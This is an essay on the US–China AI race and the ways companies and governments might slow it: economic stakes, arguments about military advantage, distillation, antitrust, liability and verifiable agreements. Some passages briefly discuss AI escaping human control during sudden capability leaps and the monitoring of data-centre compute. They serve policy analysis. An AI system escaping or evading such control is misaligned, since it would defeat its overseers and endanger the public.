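If Goldman Sachs is right that AI will raise output by about 7 percent once firms everywhere use it, the United States would gain about $2.3 trillion a year. If American companies earned all the profit from AI worldwide and kept 2 percent of the total benefit, the share Nordhaus found for past innovations, they would make about $180 billion a year. The country would then gain about 13 times as much from using AI as from owning the companies that make it. Even if those companies kept 10 percent, their profits would be about $900 billion a year, well under half of the gain from use.

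A country that bought the same AI from abroad six months late would miss half a year of the gain, a one-time loss of about $1.1 trillion for an economy the size of the United States'. This assumes the leading country is willing to sell. The United States already restricts which chips China can buy, so a government has some reason to avoid depending on a rival.

Military power is different because it depends on how strong a country is compared with its rivals. If a country had much better tools for breaking into an enemy's networks for six months, that could decide a war fought in that time. Furman, who sees no finish line in the wider economy, makes an exception for cybersecurity and espionage.

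### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for racing in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*), and wrote that its owners would completely dominate everyone else. That autumn, Amodei called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

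The argument for getting there first depends on how quickly a lead could grow. If AI takes over AI research, a lead of a few months might become one that nobody can close. The leader's AI might then be able to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run a missile defence that stopped every missile. Nuclear weapons would no longer protect the country that came second, which no government could accept.

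Faster growth would add to the advantage. The American economy is now about 1.5 times the size of China's. If it grew by 30 percent a year and China's grew by 5 percent, it would be 4.4 times the size of China's after five years. But if China reached the same growth rate six months after the United States did, the ratio would settle at about 1.7. A head start of a few months therefore isn't enough for lasting economic dominance, which requires a lead that rivals can't close.

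American officials in 2026 make the same case. President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In November he said that the United States was first, China was second and "there really is no third place" (Los Angeles Times, *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers*, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts" (80,000 Hours, *China's AI runs on American chips*).

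The claim about nuclear weapons is the weakest part of the case. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome, and other analysts expect spies to make any lead short-lived. Furman told Sweet that Americans have to accept that China will learn and copy what they figure out, and that they will copy China too. There is much better support for the more modest claim that a lead in hacking is useful while it lasts.

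### Inventing a technology and spreading it

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a general technology through their economies, whoever invented it. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the largest industrial power. Ding attributes this to American colleges, which trained large numbers of mechanical engineers who took machine tools into one industry after another. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. It never did, and Ding points out that the United States had many more people trained to put computers to use in ordinary businesses.

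In the 7 percent example, a country whose firms all adopted AI five years sooner than a rival's would gain about a third of one year's GDP. Getting each new model six months sooner would gain it about a tenth as much. On this view, a government that wants a richer country should care more about whether its hospitals and small firms can use a good model than about who has the best one.

Ding's history covers only a few industrial revolutions, and in all of them people had to learn the new technology before it could spread. General-purpose AI might shorten that stage by learning a firm's work itself. His argument is also mainly about economic power. Katzke and Futerman cite a paper on electricity that he wrote with Allan Dafoe to argue that if AI spreads gradually, as electricity did, other countries can keep up militarily by adopting it.

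### A race that defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman assume, as supporters of racing do, that the first country to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act to survive. They argue that these assumptions make racing a mistake.

If both are true, China has to treat an American project as a threat to its existence and has a reason to attack the data centres before the project succeeds. The United States could race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, if it could keep the project secret, or if its rivals thought they could win. The first condition contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed. A project that needs such enormous data centres is unlikely to stay secret. If rivals think they can win, the race is close, and the United States might lose.

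The second argument is about the risk of losing control of AI. Other countries could keep pace with gradual improvement, so only a very sudden leap in ability would give one country a decisive advantage. Developers are also most likely to lose control of a system during such a leap, and a system that could defeat China's armed forces could defeat America's too. The third argument is that whoever controlled such a system at home would have more power than democratic checks could contain.

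They conclude that each country would prefer mutual restraint to a race and would race only if it expected the other to race, as in the two-firm game when the risk is high.

The war argument is the most doubtful of the three. Rendall and colleagues point out that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and that it is hard to imagine either starting a war over research that looks harmless. Politicians may also see superintelligence as science fiction, which makes a pre-emptive attack less likely but leaves them less prepared for a system that escapes control. Rendall and colleagues still think a government might risk war if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a source of tension.

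The critique also applies only to people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. Katzke and Futerman say the dominant view in Washington in 2024 was that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China. A government could pursue that lead to improve its cyber defence and strengthen its economy without accepting either of the assumptions they attack.

### Is China running the same race?

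Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, calls the race "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2026 book chapter, and argues that there is little evidence that the Chinese government is trying to reach superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues agree that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", but worry that American racing could change that.

Chinese policy documents mostly set goals for using AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, though its numerical targets were for the size of the industry. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is close to what Ding would advise. It calls for AI agents and devices to reach more than 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

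In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave his most substantial speech on AI so far and committed China to open source, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*. A government that expected to build a decisive weapon would be unlikely to let companies give away the most advanced versions. However, open models also win customers and allies. *Kimi and Xi* discusses whether the commitment would survive a very dangerous Chinese model, and one of its scenarios is full nationalisation.

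Some Chinese companies do want superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that Eddie Wu, who runs Alibaba, announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, is pursuing AGI. So the evidence about China's goals is strongest for the government as it was in mid-2026, and the government could change its mind quickly if Chinese companies got close.

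Chinese scholars tend to present the rivalry with the United States as manageable. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argues for practical cooperation on safety alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Commentators in state media have been more combative. Asia Times (2026) reports that some said before the September summit that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared it was losing.

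### Money, chips and models

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI spending in 2026 | $840 billion | $220 billion |
| Spending as a share of GDP | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| Computing power of the leading AI companies, relative to China's | 16 | 1 |
| Best public model's score on the Artificial Analysis index, late November | 65 | 47 |

The spending figures come from a team linked to the China Finance 40 Forum, a Chinese think tank (The Korea Times' *China-US AI investment gap narrower than figures suggest*). The team argues that China is closer than people think, because total Chinese spending is about a quarter of the American total, even though Chinese technology giants spend only an eighth as much on equipment as American ones. The Chinese total includes $60 billion for training and running models. The American total is almost the same as Furman's estimate for data centres and their equipment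 alone, so the comparison may understate the gap.

The team also estimates that AI investment adds nearly 1.3 percentage points to American growth this year and less than 0.4 points to China's. The American estimate is probably too high, because Furman's, which subtracts imported equipment, is far lower.

China's disadvantage in computing power is much larger than its disadvantage in spending, mainly because American rules keep the best chips out. Chinese chipmakers' share of the country's AI chip market has risen from less than 10 percent to nearly half in three years, according to the Harvard Kennedy School, and DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's chips. But market share can rise because imports fall, so the increase doesn't show that China has enough chips.

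The best public American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scores 65 on the index, and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 (Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*). Points don't convert directly into time, but most estimates put the American lead at six to nine months, and Epoch AI's average is about seven. Trump told reporters in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, so the real lead is probably somewhat longer than public releases suggest.

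### If only the United States slowed down

Amodei thinks American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, and he treats that lead as a fixed number of months. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, argues that the lead depends partly on what American companies publish and sell, because Chinese companies learn from it.

It compares this to drafting in cycling, where a rider who follows closely behind another faces less wind. The main way to draft in AI is distillation, training a model on a better model's answers. Chinese companies can also wait until training data gets cheaper, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, or steal secrets.

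The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates from past trends that having 16 times as much computing power should put American companies about 13 months ahead. It also estimates that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that lead, which leaves a gap close to the one that Epoch AI measures.

Each extra step in ability takes several times more computing power, so giving up some computing power causes less delay than one might expect. A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings, so a 13-month difference works out to a little over three months per doubling. The table applies this arithmetic to an American limit on computing power, first assuming that drafting always recovers half of the lead and then that it always recovers 6.5 months.

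| American computing power compared with China's | Lead without drafting, months | Lead if drafting recovers half | Lead if drafting recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 times (now) | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 8 times | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 4 times | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

Halving American computing power would shorten the lead by one and a half to three and a half months, and cutting it to a quarter could remove the lead. These results fit ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits, if moderate, would use up only part of the lead. They don't apply to a complete halt. If American companies stopped, Chinese companies could match the existing American models in six or seven months and would then have to move ahead on their own.

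ChinaTalk also considers a rule that lets companies keep building but makes them wait longer to release each model. Suppose the extra wait is six months, and Chinese companies still need six or seven months after release to match a model. The models on sale would be as far apart as before, but Chinese models would be 12 or 13 months behind the ones inside American companies. The delay could therefore widen the real lead. It wouldn't slow AI development, though, and it would leave hospitals and security teams waiting for better tools.

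### How well do the assumptions hold up?

ChinaTalk admits there is little evidence for the estimate that drafting is worth 6.5 months, but the estimate can soon be tested. Anthropic says its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If drafting is worth as much as the institute thinks, Chinese models should fall further behind during 2027.

There are early signs of this. Z.AI, a Chinese company, has missed the planned November release of its next large model, partly because of the safeguards, according to sources quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Its rival Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power abroad. Washington began restricting that access on 19 November, so the effects of the safeguards and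 the chip rule will be hard to separate. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains how well its Kimi K3 model performs.

A source told Reuters that Moonshot has also started distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to copy. One careless American company could therefore undo much of the benefit of the others' safeguards. Release delays would likewise have to cover every company with a model worth copying.

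ChinaTalk assumes that Chinese companies can't replace what they copy with their own inventions, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and so tend to discover more. That is plausible, but slower American releases might push Chinese companies to try. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned the company's AI division from distilling outside models, reportedly because copying would let it catch up but never get ahead (AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*). If more companies did the same, the American lead would grow at first, but China might later depend less on copying.

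Coding is the most worrying exception. According to ChinaTalk, it is where Chinese companies have drafted behind American ones most and are closest to the frontier. They can copy the code that an American model writes, test it and train on the results, even if they never see the model's reasoning. Coding is also the skill that speeds up AI research. If the United States limited the use of AI to build better AI, and Chinese companies began using it that way on a large scale, estimates based on compute would understate how fast they caught up.

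*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models a similar danger as a game in which each country either races or pauses. If a disaster would be bad enough, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway. The laggard may still race, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake. The paper finds that both sides are most likely to race when they are nearly level. An American slowdown is therefore safest while the American lead is large, and becomes less safe as the slowdown reduces that lead.

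Small safety measures hardly raise this problem. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists the main proposals in American bills, such as publishing a safety policy, protecting whistleblowers and testing whether a model could hack infrastructure, and calls them cheap. The risk from China is a reason to be careful about cutting computing power to a quarter, but a poor argument against making companies report dangerous test results.

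### How large a lead is enough?

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, she reports that nobody had a clear answer, and argues that people respond to news of a larger lead by finding another advantage that China might have.

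Talent is one example. China produces many of the best AI researchers, but of 100 Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. Electricity is another example. China generates about twice as much as the United States, but Chinese industry uses almost two thirds of it, and extra power can't make up for a shortage of chips.

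Qian says data matters less than it once did because companies now put more of their computing power into later training, which needs specialised material. She cites an estimate that this stage used 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power in early 2024 and will use 55 percent by late 2026.

She is probably right that none of these would let China overtake during a slowdown of a few months. They matter more over ten years, especially for economic gains, because a country with cheap power and many engineers may spread AI through its factories faster. According to Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), China leads in AI for physical machines and the United States leads in software.

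Her account also explains why the lead has not yet produced restraint. In September Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", partly because of its large lead. Sacks had used a much smaller lead to argue for the same thing. If officials draw the same conclusion from a six-month lead as from an eighteen-month one, measuring the lead more precisely won't change policy.

### What the two governments agreed

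Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, the first since a single round of talks in May 2024. They met again in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| Subject | What they agreed or said | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Established, with the next exchange by November | Written statements by both governments, September |
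| AI incidents | A channel for the two governments to contact each other | Written statements by both governments, September |
| Human control | Xi said that AI should always remain under it | China's account of the November meeting |
| "Joint guardrails" | Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to some | Trump's press conference, 20 November |
| Military decisions | Humans should always be involved | A television interview with the US Treasury Secretary, 20 November |

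The September commitments are the firmest, because both governments published them. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American fact sheet, which calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The communication channel doesn't limit what anyone may build, but it could help if an AI system run by a company in one country broke into computers in the other, since each government could ask whether the attack was deliberate. Before the meeting, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*.

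The November promises are vaguer. Trump gave no details of the guardrails, and WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) notes that nobody has said when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the leaders had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions human control of AI in general but no agreement about weapons.

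Such an agreement would go further than the statement by Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "major military actions" is vague, and without a shared text each government can decide for itself which actions count.

The competition over chips continued during the talks. The American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met. The next day Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and might accept selling none, though he conceded that China would then make its own. The two leaders agreed to meet at the G20 summit in Florida in December, where they could put the guardrails in writing.

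## What could make companies and countries hold back despite the prize?

Companies and countries have given up valuable technologies before. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, lists about ten technologies that have developed far more slowly than they could have because people worried about safety or ethics. They include nuclear energy, fracking and geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet). She concludes that economic forces are weaker than most people think. The four cases in the table are among the best known.

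| Technology | What people gave up | Who enforced it | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, from 1974 | Some experiments for months, riskier ones for years | Scientists, then the agency that funded them | Little, because nobody had a product yet |
| Human germline editing | Babies with edited genes | Criminal law in many countries | Small so far |
| Supersonic airliners, from 1971 | An American airliner and flights over land | Congress and aviation regulators | Probably none |
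| CFCs, from 1987 | A family of gases used in fridges and spray cans | Governments, through a treaty | About 2 percent of the largest producer's sales |

In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms, because nobody knew whether an altered bacterium might cause disease. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under safety rules, which the US National Institutes of Health later made a condition of its grants. The rules didn't bind private companies, but most followed them, and by 1982 American regulators had approved insulin made by altered bacteria.

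Germline editing changes an embryo's genes in a way that its descendants inherit. In 2019 a Chinese court sentenced the scientist He Jiankui to three years in prison for using it on embryos that became babies. Grace notes that countries avoid the technology without an explicit agreement, although it might make them more competitive. But parents can already avoid many inherited diseases by testing embryos, and a country would wait decades for any advantage.

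Supersonic airliners are a weaker example of restraint because giving them up may have saved money. Congress stopped funding Boeing's version in 1971, and regulators banned supersonic flights over American land in 1973 because of the noise. The British and French Concorde flew passengers for 27 years without earning back its development cost.

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-damaging CFCs, did most to change incentives. It restricts trade in CFCs with countries outside it, and richer members help poorer ones pay for substitutes, so joining became cheaper than staying out. DuPont, the largest producer, was also developing substitutes to sell. American officials estimated that the treaty would cost the United States about $21 billion and prevent more than $3 trillion of harm.

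The usual reply is that none of these four technologies offered a prize or a military advantage comparable to general-purpose AI, which is true. But some other neglected technologies would have brought the world a great deal. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, about as much as Goldman Sachs expects from generative AI. However, a country that cools the planet cools it for everyone, so it keeps only a small part of the benefit, which makes it easier to hold back.

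Countries have given up weapons too. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they abandoned. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also dropped plans to spread radioactive dust as a weapon. Maas warns that the motives are hard to separate, because cost and political infighting often mattered as much as caution. He finds that states held back more easily when a project would take a long time, had no profitable uses along the way and belonged to a single institution. AI differs on the last two conditions, because several companies are building it and they sell their unfinished technology for tens of billions of dollars a year.

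Grace thinks people don't always need an agreement to hold back. For example, people everywhere avoid eating sand because nobody wants to eat it. Similarly, if the heads of AI companies all believed that the next system would kill them, they would have no prize to race for. But they would all have to share that belief, and a single optimistic company can keep the others racing.

### Rules that bind everyone

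A law can remove the gain from rushing. In the two-firm game, at a 10 percent risk of disaster, a firm that rushes against a careful rival expects to gain $300 billion. To deter the firm, the average fine would have to exceed that, after allowing for the chance that the firm isn't caught. A regulator that can block rushed systems has an easier job, because rushing against a careful rival no longer pays if the regulator blocks at least three out of every eight.

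Amodei wants regulators to have that power. The five principles in his November essay would apply only to frontier companies, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or use it internally, as well as when they released it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would check models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, and regulators could block training, internal use or release.
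- Outside evaluators would have the access of an employee at every frontier company.
- For an initial 60 to 90 days, companies couldn't use a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match.

Waits across six generations of models, the number Häggström assumed, would total 12 to 18 months. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But as with Anthropic's own 14-day wait, the true delay would be shorter. If each new model doubled researchers' speed, a 90-day wait would set them back by 45 days, and six such waits by about nine months.

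Andrew Yoon, head of research at the non-profit CivAI, says that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be, so regulators might approve unsafe models and companies would carry on with "a stamp of approval". This is a serious problem for the fifth principle, which has no proposed thresholds yet. It matters less for the waiting period, because a regulator can enforce a fixed wait mostly by checking dates.

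Congress may also pass something much weaker. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted a single federal bill, an October draft that would have let the government block dangerous models only when they threatened imminent catastrophe. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities, but Bullock predicts Anthropic will keep opposing strong laws. The company's response to a strong bill would show whether Bullock is right.

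A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further, permanently banning superintelligent AI and pausing advanced development until Congress passed comprehensive rules. In the other direction, a proposed Frontier AI Act would override state laws for three years, which a Utah legislator calls "a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A weak national law that overrides state laws could leave the public with less protection than the states would have provided.

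### Agreements between competitors

Companies could agree to slow down without waiting for Congress, but antitrust law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds, such as price fixing and plain agreements to limit output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown as a limit on output.

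Safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had stopped its members from competing on price. The court rejected the association's argument that cheap engineering would endanger the public.

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the makers of these chatbots on behalf of paying users. They argue that the companies' heads publicly agreed to slow down and that this makes subscriptions worth less. They say the law does not allow "competitors to decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*). They don't object to the companies asking the government for rules (Business Standard, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown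 pact'*, 2026).

The plaintiffs will have to show an agreement, and posts praising a rival's essay are weak evidence of one. Google also released four models in the weeks that followed. But antitrust plaintiffs can win three times their losses, so even a weak suit gives company lawyers a reason to reject coordination with rivals. Just Security reports that in-house lawyers already won't let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security because the law is too unclear.

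Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and didn't need a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, because the combination would protect them from new competitors.

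Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier company with a concern.

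Antitrust guidance would do more to help companies share warnings than to help them slow down together. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies said that rivals could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the same approach could cover model flaws and incident reports, but that discussing release dates, training budgets or the pace of development is much riskier. Courts don't have to follow the agencies' guidance, so private suits could continue.

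A statute would give firmer protection. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from July, contains an antitrust exemption, but it is about security threats such as the theft of model weights.

In Fudenberg and Koh's models, firms hold back more easily when they can see each other's progress. If embedded evaluators published how far each company had got, rivals would learn it without talking to one another, which could avoid part of the antitrust problem. A company that slows down on its own, or because a law requires it, doesn't need an antitrust exemption.

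### Making companies pay for disasters

Liability makes a company pay for more of the damage it causes. In his November essay, Amodei argues that AI companies should pay for harm when they fail to take reasonable care, and that obeying safety regulations shouldn't protect them from lawsuits. He doesn't think liability is enough by itself, and neither does Mowshowitz, who says the incentives are misaligned.

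Limited liability is the main reason the risk of causing a disaster doesn't make companies hold back more. A $100 trillion disaster would hurt Anthropic's shareholders no more than a $2 trillion one, because either would bankrupt the company.

Compulsory insurance could make companies hold back by making them pay for the risk of disaster. If there were a 10 percent chance of a $100 trillion disaster, a fair premium would be $10 trillion, and a company that expected to make $10 trillion would gain nothing by going ahead. But no insurer could pay a claim that large, and if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to compensate.

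The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, because a company that caused a catastrophe might no longer exist to pay for it. Suppose one in a thousand accidents of a certain kind would become a $100 trillion disaster. A company that caused a minor accident of that kind would then owe an extra $100 billion. Courts would have to estimate the probability of disaster, which experts dispute, and the method would fail if the first serious accident were the catastrophe itself.

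### Making it cheaper to lose

Rivals rush because the winner gets so much more than the loser. Suppose that in the two-firm game, at a 10 percent risk, the winner has to give the loser a third of its $1 trillion prize. A firm that rushes against a careful rival then expects $500 billion, the same as if it took care. When the technology is safer, the loser's share has to be larger to remove the gain from rushing, and at a 1 percent risk it has to be almost half.

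The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise by AI companies to give away part of their profits if those profits become enormous, for example more than 1 percent of world output. That is now about $1.3 trillion a year, so the promise costs companies nothing today. The clause would spread the gains more widely but would hardly slow the race, because the money would go to the public and not to the losing company. If a company's prize is ten times its potential loss, giving away a fifth of the prize lowers the highest risk at which rushing is worthwhile from 45 percent to 44 percent. A company that rich could also fight hard to avoid paying.

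In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leading developer that trusted this promise could take its time, because OpenAI wouldn't be trying to overtake it. However, OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough, and its investors would have strong reasons to object. Keeping the promise would probably also require an agreement with a competitor not to compete, which could violate antitrust law.

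Countries could make a similar bargain, in which the leader offers others cheap access to its AI or a share of the income if they don't build their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since countries that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear power. But the leader couldn't share a military lead without losing it, and a country that depended on a rival's AI could lose access in a dispute. The offer would therefore appeal less to China than to countries with little chance of winning the race.

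### Agreements that governments can check

If two governments agree to slow down, each needs to know that the other is complying. Amodei thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest measure to agree on with authoritarian states, according to the Los Angeles Times. He expects testing models before release to be harder, a speed limit on self-improving AI harder still, and a full pause hardest. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Satellites could count missile silos, but they can't show whether the chips in a data centre are serving customers or training a new model.

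The AI Futures Project proposes a detailed solution to this in its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to prevent runaway self-improvement and delay superintelligence until 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, which publish their research methods, and each can check on the other. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, report that about 99 percent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. At current American spending, the later equipment would cost between $0.8 billion and $8.4 billion a year.

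The remaining 1 percent of computing power could supply a secret project. The Institute for Progress estimates that having sixteen times as much computing power gives a lead of about 13 months, so a project with a hundredth of the total would start nearly two years behind. Kokotajlo's team expects it to stay behind because the open projects would keep advancing. If the open projects stopped completely, a secret project could catch up, and better algorithms would let it do so with fewer chips every year, so inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

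A deal could also collapse after both sides had built far more data centres, and the race would then resume at a faster pace. Plan A therefore requires both sides to destroy the data centres built since the agreement, but governments might refuse when the time came. Plan A puts the chance that anything like it happens at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, partly because slower American progress would also slow China.

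Other countries could apply pressure without either government's consent. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr propose that India, Japan, Brazil, the European Union and others admit AI products to their markets only after safety tests and independent audits, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions worked similarly. But a condition on sales wouldn't stop a company from using an untested model internally to build the next one.

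### A slowdown with very fast growth

Companies and countries might give up much less by holding back than the word "slowdown" suggests. In Plan A, the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and countries then limit growth to one doubling a year. At that rate, output rises tenfold in a little over three years, compared with ten years in Russell's faster case. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who signed an open letter in favour of pacing, wants a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*). Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, it would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did.

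The growth figures come from a scenario, and the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only 3.5 percent a year even with rapid progress in AI. A slowdown sacrifices little growth if the economists are right, because AI adds little, and delays part of an enormous gain by some years if Kokotajlo is right. Either way, the argument is more persuasive to a government than to a company, which would lose customers if it slowed down alone.

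Voters might want to go even slower. In Plan A, only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and everyone else relies on a citizens' dividend that future governments would have to keep paying.
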